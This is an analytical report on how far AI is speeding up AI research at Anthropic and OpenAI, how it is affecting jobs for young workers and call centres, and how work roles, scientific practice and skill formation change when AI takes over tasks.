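The Anthropic Institute published earlier, more detailed figures in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the institute says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies researchers more than doubled their output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

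In one regular test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic can't expect to train its real models 52 times faster. But the models all started from the same code, so the difference between their results shows a very large improvement.

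Anthropic also ran a harder test, of judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

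Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly, so the 64% win rate doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher. In a control sample of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Mythos Preview would win most decisions overall only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of them. The rise in win rate from one model to the next is better evidence that the models' judgement is improving, though the judge was also a Claude model.

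Anthropic also gave a group of agents a whole research problem: how well can a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one? Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

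#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured how often agents completed, without help, the tasks its researchers actually gave them. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The other rows are rough estimates of time horizons, calculated by putting those two success rates into a METR-style curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
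| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate on its own tasks. At 80%, it hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but the tasks they could do reliably stayed short. An estimate from two points is crude, especially at 80%, but Naam also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents after allowing for unclear and impossible tasks. The figure for Google's agents is about nine minutes. Extrapolating from test scores would give nearly nine hours.

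Part of that gap exists because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so a job that takes them 16 minutes might take METR's hired programmers much longer. Naam thinks this familiarity could account for a factor of up to ten, but the whole gap is a factor of 33.

Success also varied by type of work. Agents completed 79% of the jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned as the agents improved. If the researchers started assigning harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement, and if they learned to pick tasks that suited the agents, the figures overstate it.

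The main ideas still came mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers in safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the key ideas behind the company's two newest models. Some who worked on the first and largest stage of training said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought people still had better judgement about which ideas to pursue, but had no confidence that this would last.

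### Why people overestimate their own gains

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much. By October, users of its best internal model put the figure at about 12 times. METR regarded these later answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI and staff who each did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

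Experiments give good reason to doubt that AI is speeding up its own progress. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks from their own projects, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

Later tools seem to have helped more. In February 2026 METR reported that some of the same programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both results were compatible with no gain. The true benefit could be much larger, because the trial tended to leave out the people and tasks that gained most from AI. The trial also used older models on volunteers' software projects, so it is better evidence of how badly people judge their own speed than of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic today.

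OpenAI asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of its people. That treats 60 people with agents as worth about 100 without them, so the agents multiply each person's value by about 1.7. The answers are still opinions, but this is a better question because it makes people weigh AI against something they need. The 1.7 estimate is also much closer to METR's estimate for the whole of Anthropic than to the figure of 12.

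### Whether the acceleration will last

AI can speed up research without setting off an explosion. Some of the gain from each improvement may be lost before it reaches the next model, which sceptics call lossy self-improvement. Human review of code and the supply of chips for experiments, two bottlenecks described earlier, could cause this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

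Suppose AI has raised the pace of progress from 1 to 2 in one year, and each later year adds half as much as the year before. The pace goes to 2.5, then 2.75, and never passes 3. If the pace instead doubles each year, it goes to 4 and then 8. One year of data can't distinguish these cases, because both start with the same doubling. METR found no serious limit in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

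Anthropic's next few models will help test Ord's explanation. If a one-off increase in model size caused much of the acceleration, later models of similar size should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If their scores keep rising nearly twice as fast, that explanation will no longer hold. Applying the same test to OpenAI's and Google's models would show whether Anthropic was mainly catching up.

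Companies could also test every new model on a fixed set of real research tasks, so that changes in what staff delegate wouldn't affect the results. The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time is especially worth tracking, because people will be able to leave much more of the work unchecked if it starts doubling every few months. If it stays near 15 minutes, human review will probably keep limiting the pace of AI progress.

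The amount of AI work behind each gain matters too. OpenAI's agents now do 11 times as much work per researcher as they did earlier in 2026. If AI work keeps growing at that rate and models improve no faster, the returns on that work are falling steeply. If progress speeds up while spending and computing power grow at their usual rates, the feedback is getting stronger.

A randomised trial inside a company would be the best way to measure how much AI contributes to AI progress. Few researchers would agree to work without AI now, but a company could give each new model to half its teams a month before the rest. It could then compare how much the two groups improved the next model with the same computing power.

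## How fast are jobs changing?

The American job market looks fairly ordinary. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and fell to 4.0% in November. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. Finance has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*.

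These figures show that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment, but they could miss a slowdown in hiring. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* attributes the fall in unemployment, from 4.5% a year earlier, to a smaller workforce. Economists think that, because of retirements and a crackdown on immigration, the economy now needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. A hiring slowdown that would have raised unemployment two years ago might not raise it now.

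Official unemployment rates by education also leave out many people at the start of their careers. The October rates, 2.6% for people with a bachelor's degree and 3.8% for those who stopped at high school, cover only people aged 25 and over. According to the same news report, young Americans "have virtually been locked out of the labour market".

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by "exposure", a rating of how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

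Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. It rose by about 10% in the other three fifths, so young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

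Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. In some occupations people mostly delegate tasks to it, and in others they mostly work through tasks with it. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in delegation. Working with Claude had no clear link with young people's employment, but it was associated with a gain of about 2% for workers aged 41 to 49. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general hiring slump wouldn't obviously produce it.

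### Other possible causes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In a review of the research, Brookings describes a study by Iscenko and Millet which found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT. If higher borrowing costs hurt software firms and banks most, young people in exposed occupations would have suffered even without AI.

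Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations that were similarly sensitive to interest rates. They did the same for education and for remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. The table compares young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. The 95% ranges come from the study's standard errors.

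| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

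Allowing for education makes much more difference. This may be because AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes some of AI's own effect. Or the market for graduates may have weakened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is the better estimate. Education can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

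Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, during the pandemic, because people could do much of the work from home. Their lead over the least exposed occupations rose by about 13 points and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 or so are a decline from 2018 and 2019 in how young workers in exposed occupations were doing relative to those in the least exposed.

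According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 when the fullest set of controls is used. Other causes probably explain the earlier part of the decline, and even the later part may not all be due to AI. In the year to the latest update, in October 2026, young women's employment fell by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations, but also by 3.6% in the least exposed.

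### Firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

If AI is reducing the hiring of young people, the reduction should be larger at firms that use it. ADP's data can't be used to test this because the firms are anonymous, but Danish data can. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. The study linked their answers to government records of pay, hours and employment up to December 2024, then compared changes among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among similar ones that hadn't.

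On average, adopting a chatbot had no detectable effect on a worker's earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, as it had in America, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Hiring, dismissals and total pay didn't differ between these workplaces either.

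This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a firm buys an AI tool and stops recruiting graduates. It doesn't entirely rule out an effect from AI, though. At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor paid for them, about 40% of workers had used one for work anyway, so the comparison group wasn't free of AI. Firms might also delay hiring because they expect to need fewer people, even if they haven't adopted AI yet.

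The more serious limitation is that the Danish records stop at the end of 2024, when most people were still using AI to answer questions and draft text, and before agents could work alone for hours. The records therefore include only the first year in which the American decline can be clearly distinguished from the effects of other causes.

Danish chatbot adopters who switched occupations tended to move into better-paid ones where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They were too few to affect the average. People who change careers successfully may be more inclined to try new tools, so AI may not have caused their gains.

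### Why some surveys show so little

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that 22- to 25-year-olds held 7.4% of the jobs in its ADP sample when ChatGPT appeared. About 57% of these workers were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so they held roughly 4.2% of all jobs in the sample. An 11% fall in those jobs is less than half a percent of total employment. If the whole country had matched the sample, it would have lost about 750,000 of these jobs over 43 months. That is around 17,500 a month, which is too few for the government's survey of employers to detect reliably, because the smallest monthly change it can reliably detect is about 122,000.

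The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a much larger effect. In an article for Brookings, its researchers measured how American workers were distributed among occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should have lost workers. The researchers found broad stability instead. That was a good test of the headlines about mass job losses in 2025, but a measure covering workers of all ages would barely change if there were fewer openings for 23-year-olds.

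The Brookings review also describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who used the government's household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations than among others. But official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Graduates who have never had a job aren't counted in any occupation, so a shortage of first jobs in programming wouldn't raise the unemployment figure for programmers.

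Studies of movement between jobs come closer to the payroll results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined the household survey with official data on job openings. They found that since language models arrived, the likelihood of finding a job or switching jobs has fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI than for other groups.

The choice of sample also matters. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes no new firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The true gap behind that 2-point estimate could easily be zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education,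 health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey.

The sources also measure "exposure" differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use a rating of what AI could do, Anthropic's data record what people ask Claude to do, and the Danish survey covers what workers and employers have adopted. An occupation can score high on the first and low on the others. The American payroll results hold up under five alternative ratings, so they probably don't depend on the choice of rating. But none of those ratings can show whether a particular employer hired fewer people because of AI.

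Together, the studies make it likely that young people are finding it harder to get into office jobs exposed to AI, and plausible that AI explains a good part of the difficulty since 2024. The payroll researchers caution in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

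### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to change, because their work is conversation, much of it routine. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-tracking firm Revelio Labs, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's launch they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing.

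Workers who leave seldom move to better-paid jobs. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get more from a product) or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These workers still have jobs, so unemployment rates don't measure their lost pay.

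In the Philippines, by contrast, call centre employment seems to have grown. According to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, it nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million. That is an average of nearly 8% a year, but much of the growth may have come before the worldwide peak in 2023.

A worldwide decline and Philippine growth can both be real if companies are moving work as well as automating it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI removes language barriers. An earlier AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If companies are moving work this way, some of the jobs American call centres lost went to people in Manila rather than to software, and the same technology could later eliminate those jobs there.

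AI also seems to finish few customer conversations alone. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta, which sells AI to call centres, in which AI resolved 9% of conversations by itself and shared another 76% with people. AI therefore took part in about 85% of these conversations, but employment has fallen by only around 2% a year since its peak.

### Whole pieces of paid work

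It is more useful for employers to know whether AI can finish an entire assignment to a professional standard, because a shared conversation still needs a person. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company launched in November 2026. On a set of multi-step professional assignments, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. It also passed legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate, on a test that gives a score of zero for any serious factual error, such as an invented citation.

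These results compare one model with another, so they don't show how close either comes to a professional's work. Each legal assignment also came with a detailed brief, and in many jobs much of the difficulty is working out what the brief should be.

In a test on real spreadsheets and financial reports, Astra also answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got each of the others wrong at least once, so the reliability problem described earlier remains.

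Still, AI can now attempt much larger assignments than before. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work, describes asking Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need 20 minutes of attention a month. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and produced the first issues of a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects were coming. The business would still need customers. Mollick considers the model almost as good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks, but points out that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

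### Users and working hours

Workers have adopted chatbots faster than any earlier technology, according to research that Humlum and Vestergaard cite, and in surveys, close to half of American workers report using them. The comparison makes AI's spread look more impressive than it is, though, because a person can become a user by typing one question into a free website.

The American survey of August 2024 described earlier found many users but few hours of use. The Danish survey, from a few months later, shows how much employers affect this gap:

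| Danish workplaces in exposed occupations, late 2024 | Have used a chatbot for work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, tools or training | About 40% | About 7% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

With full support from the employer, the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot slightly more than doubled, but daily use quadrupled. In those workplaces, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. For eight-hour days, that is at least 2.4% of the total working time of all workers there. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which helps explain why their recorded hours didn't change.

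Computers went through a similar period. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains came in the following decade. People have adopted AI much faster than they adopted computers, but we can't tell from these surveys whether it is changing the working day any faster. The surveys are also old by now, particularly for programmers.

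### What the next two years could show

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In ADP's data, young people's employment in exposed occupations fell 11% in 43 months. At that rate, it would take about 21 years to halve. Halving it by 2030 would require the decline to speed up from about 3% a year to roughly 15%. That is possible if agents become reliable, but the employment data show no sign of it yet.

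Each view implies a different pattern by the end of 2028:

| Measure | Very fast change | Change over decades | Bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours that involve AI | Passes half in most office jobs | Rises slowly outside software | Rises quickly |
| Young workers in exposed occupations | The gap widens sharply and spreads to people in their thirties and forties | The gap levels off or closes | The gap widens, but experienced workers keep their jobs |
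| Dismissals in exposed occupations | Rise steeply | Stay near normal | Rise in a few occupations, such as customer service |
| Total employment | Falls as offices cut jobs faster than others hire | Follows the ordinary business cycle | Holds up, with more people in care and other hands-on work |

If the gap for young workers keeps widening at its recent pace, it will reach about 28% by mid-2028. That would hurt graduates, but it would fit the bottleneck view at least as well as the fast one. A spread to older workers would be stronger evidence for the fast view, because they have experience that AI has so far not replaced.

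Hiring already looks a little like the bottleneck pattern. Over the year before October 2026, health care added an average of 31,000 jobs a month, while the whole economy added 48,000. But an ageing population needs more care regardless of AI, so the evidence would be stronger if offices began to produce much more with the same staff.

Two years of ordinary employment figures would be weaker evidence against very fast change than they might seem. They would count against Amodei's prediction but wouldn't contradict MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose decade of fast change might not have begun by then. A gradual loss of human influence might not show up in employment figures at all, since people could keep their jobs while firms let AI make more of the decisions and workers' share of income fell.

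In early December 2026, economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days, so if young people's job prospects worsen in 2027, higher rates will again be a possible cause. Repeating the Danish study, this time looking at AI agents, would help to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. If firms that hand whole assignments to agents start hiring fewer beginners than similar firms that don't, AI will be a much more likely cause. If hiring falls equally at both, interest rates or the wider economy would be the better explanation.

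## How roles at work change when AI does the tasks

Employment figures count jobs, so they can miss large changes in the work people do under the same job title. When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the remaining ones can become more valuable, or the whole job can disappear. The outcome depends mainly on whether the remaining tasks still need a person, and on how much more of the service people buy as it gets cheaper.

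### A job of five tasks

Imagine a home inspector who does five tasks for each inspection: searching the building's records, examining the house, estimating repair costs, writing the report, and explaining the findings to the buyer while taking responsibility for any mistakes. Each task takes two hours, so at $50 an hour an inspection costs $500. Buyers in the area order 100 inspections a month.

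Suppose AI can now search the records, estimate the costs and write the report for almost nothing. An inspection then takes the inspector four hours, and competition brings the price down to $200.

| What happens | Inspector's hours per inspection | Inspections a month | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI does three tasks, and orders hardly grow | 4 | 120 | 480 |
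| AI does three tasks, and orders grow 2.5 times | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| AI does three tasks, and orders grow fourfold | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| AI does all five tasks | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Total hours stay the same if buyers together spend as much on inspections as before, as when orders rise from 100 at $500 to 250 at $200. The elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly orders respond to price. A 60% price cut multiplies total hours by 0.4^(1 − e), so hours fall when e is below 1 and rise when it is above 1. If only 300 houses a month are for sale, though, orders can't grow much beyond 300, and further automation will then reduce the work.

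Pay depends on which tasks are left. An inspection that used to take the inspector ten hours now takes four, so at the old price of $500, each hour would bring in $125 instead of $50. If few people can tell a harmless crack from a dangerous one, inspectors may keep some of that gain. If writing the report was the hard part, many more people can now do the job, and pay may fall below $50 an hour even while orders rise.

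A job can also disappear while people still do some of its tasks. For example, buyers don't need a home inspector if they can film the house themselves and an insurer covers any mistakes.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives several cases in which demand grew enough to protect jobs. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown, partly because faster scanning led to more scans. Translation software came close to human quality nearly ten years ago, but the number of translators has stayed roughly stable.

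These cases are better evidence for the middle rows of the table than for any general rule. The number of tellers later fell, once customers could bank by phone and needed branches less. Headcounts also don't measure pay, and a translator who corrects a machine's drafts may earn less than one who wrote the translation. In all of Narayanan's cases, the machines did only part of the job.

### From writing to choosing

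This change is furthest along in software. Anthropic says its staff normally take on broader work as they gain experience. Beginners carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. AI has been taking over this work in the same order, starting with the tasks given to beginners.

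Writing code was the first task AI took over. One employee told colleagues they hadn't written any code in about five months. People still had to direct the work, but they have needed to give fewer and fewer directions. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Success means finishing without corrections, as judged by another Claude model. When an update was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting in two hours, a job that would normally have taken two or three days.

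Next, reviewing became the slow part. Suppose an engineer spends seven hours a day writing code and one hour reviewing a colleague's. If the team produces eight times as much code, as Anthropic's engineers now do, each engineer has eight hours of reviewing a day, which fills the workday even if writing the code takes no time.

Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review, with a Claude model now checking every proposed code change before it is merged. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That would make it a valuable second check, but it would still have missed the other two-thirds.

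The last step is choosing what to work on. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so they spend more effort deciding which experiments are worth running. The company thinks people are still better than AI at this, and at knowing which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

When AI does the tasks, relationships between coworkers change too. One employee said work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script to run. Each favour left a small debt and made two people more aware of each other. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no debt, but the employee saw each question to it as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another admitted that when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Anthropic selected these remarks from internal discussions,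 so they don't show how common the feelings are. They suggest a practical loss, though, because people who helped one another also learned who knew what, and a reviewer needs that knowledge when something goes wrong.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists report a similar shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

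Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what AI had produced. The study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relied on their own estimates of time saved. The finding about bottlenecks is a little more convincing, because scientists can notice a backlog of untested ideas more easily than they can estimate how much time they saved.

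How much of a scientist's role changes depends on how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in Lean, but to learn what a predicted protein does, a biologist has to make it and test it in a living system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove delays in validation. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation still works for only a limited range of physical experiments, mostly in chemistry.

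When AI does the tasks, choosing which ones to do becomes more important. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI system for scientists, told Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, that the constraint was moving from running experiments to deciding which to run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that researchers have to choose well before they reach the laboratory, because simulations and requests to AI models also cost money.

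However, AI does some of this choosing too. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. When scientists were looking for a research direction, they often asked AI to suggest one, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it and asked AI to improve or assess it. They asked for clarification, checks or changes after only about a third of their requests, though more often when the work needed greater expertise.

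If many scientists take suggestions from the same few models, they may all study the same things. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared research that used AI tools with research that didn't. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* reports figures from the later version in Nature, which covered 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5% and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain some of the extra papers. The narrowing is harder to explain that way, and it resembles the loss of small favours at Anthropic.

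### When the product no longer proves the skill

Until recently, a difficult proof was good evidence that its author understood the subject. STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous conferences. For 2027 the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, and in November 2026 their public list showed 1,665, even though they had limited each author to five submissions.

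Authors submitting to STOC may use AI freely, but they must now include a video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and a human author must give the talk on camera. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. An author's role therefore shifts from producing the proof towards explaining and answering for it.

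The rule is an experiment, and its obvious weakness is that an author could rehearse a script that AI wrote. But an author who prepares well enough to give a convincing talk might come to understand the proof, which is what the organisers want. Another drawback is that 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each last almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watches each video.

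A hobby community that rebuilt the source code of old video games lost more. The website Decomp.dev tracked the volunteers' attempts. In "matching decompilation", people write code that a computer can turn into exactly the same program as the original game. This could take a team years. Some volunteers wanted to preserve games or run them on new machines, and others simply enjoyed the challenge.

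Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* reports that AI caught up quickly. Early in 2026, models still needed a lot of human cleanup and cost too much for what they produced. Later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, worked longer, faster and more cheaply. In October the hub's creator, known as Encounter, closed its public index and leaderboard. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Encounter's explanation that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People were copying projects that volunteers had built by hand, using AI to "finish" them, and contributing little in return. The progress bar, which used to reflect months of shared effort, had become "a hollow numbers game".

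Encounter believes AI helps a great deal with this work when people guide it and review the code. But volunteers had wanted to understand the games and work on them together, and the leaderboard measured only finished code. Paid work is different because customers mostly want the result. Still, employers use finished work to decide who is skilled and whom to promote, and they will need another way to judge, as STOC did.

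### How beginners learn

AI is best at the tasks on the lowest step of Anthropic's ladder, where people used to learn the skills they needed for the higher steps. A programmer who has fixed hundreds of small bugs has a good idea of where the next one may be, but someone who starts out as a reviewer hasn't had that practice.

Employers also have less reason to train beginners. Suppose a beginner costs a firm $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $50,000, so training costs the firm $10,000. If AI can do the routine work for $1,000, the firm is now paying $59,000 for training. The trained worker can then leave for a rival, so each firm would prefer that another firm do the training. This could help explain the fall in young people's hiring, although we can't confirm this from the employment data.

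Some direct evidence suggests that AI can hinder learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to learn unfamiliar programming tools, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The study covered a single short session, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

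Experienced people may lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. But a drop of that size within months is a good reason to keep testing people without AI.

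Narayanan has noticed something similar in his own work, which he calls a "dependence spiral". He is tempted to use AI for the tasks he does badly, and then he loses what little skill he had. He tries to master a task before handing it over, and spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and methods. A professor can make time for this more easily than a junior employee with deadlines. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% felt they had enough training in them.

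Firms could treat practice as part of the job, as airlines do with flight simulators. Beginners might solve a problem alone and then compare their answer with AI's, or look for errors a supervisor has planted in AI's work. AI could make this practice cheaper, since it can explain mistakes at any hour. The Shen and Tamkin result suggests that how people use an AI assistant affects how much they learn, so a firm that measures only output will probably encourage uses that teach them less.

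### Steering AI, or handing over the steering

Narayanan hopes for what he calls "co-superintelligence", in which people stay in control of AI and use it to do far more than either could alone. He compares the change in people's roles to one in shipping. People in a rowing boat chose the direction while they rowed. Once engines did the physical work, steering and navigation became specialised jobs. He expects people in AI research to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them, and suggests, as a rough guess, that about half the papers at a major conference could be about evaluation.

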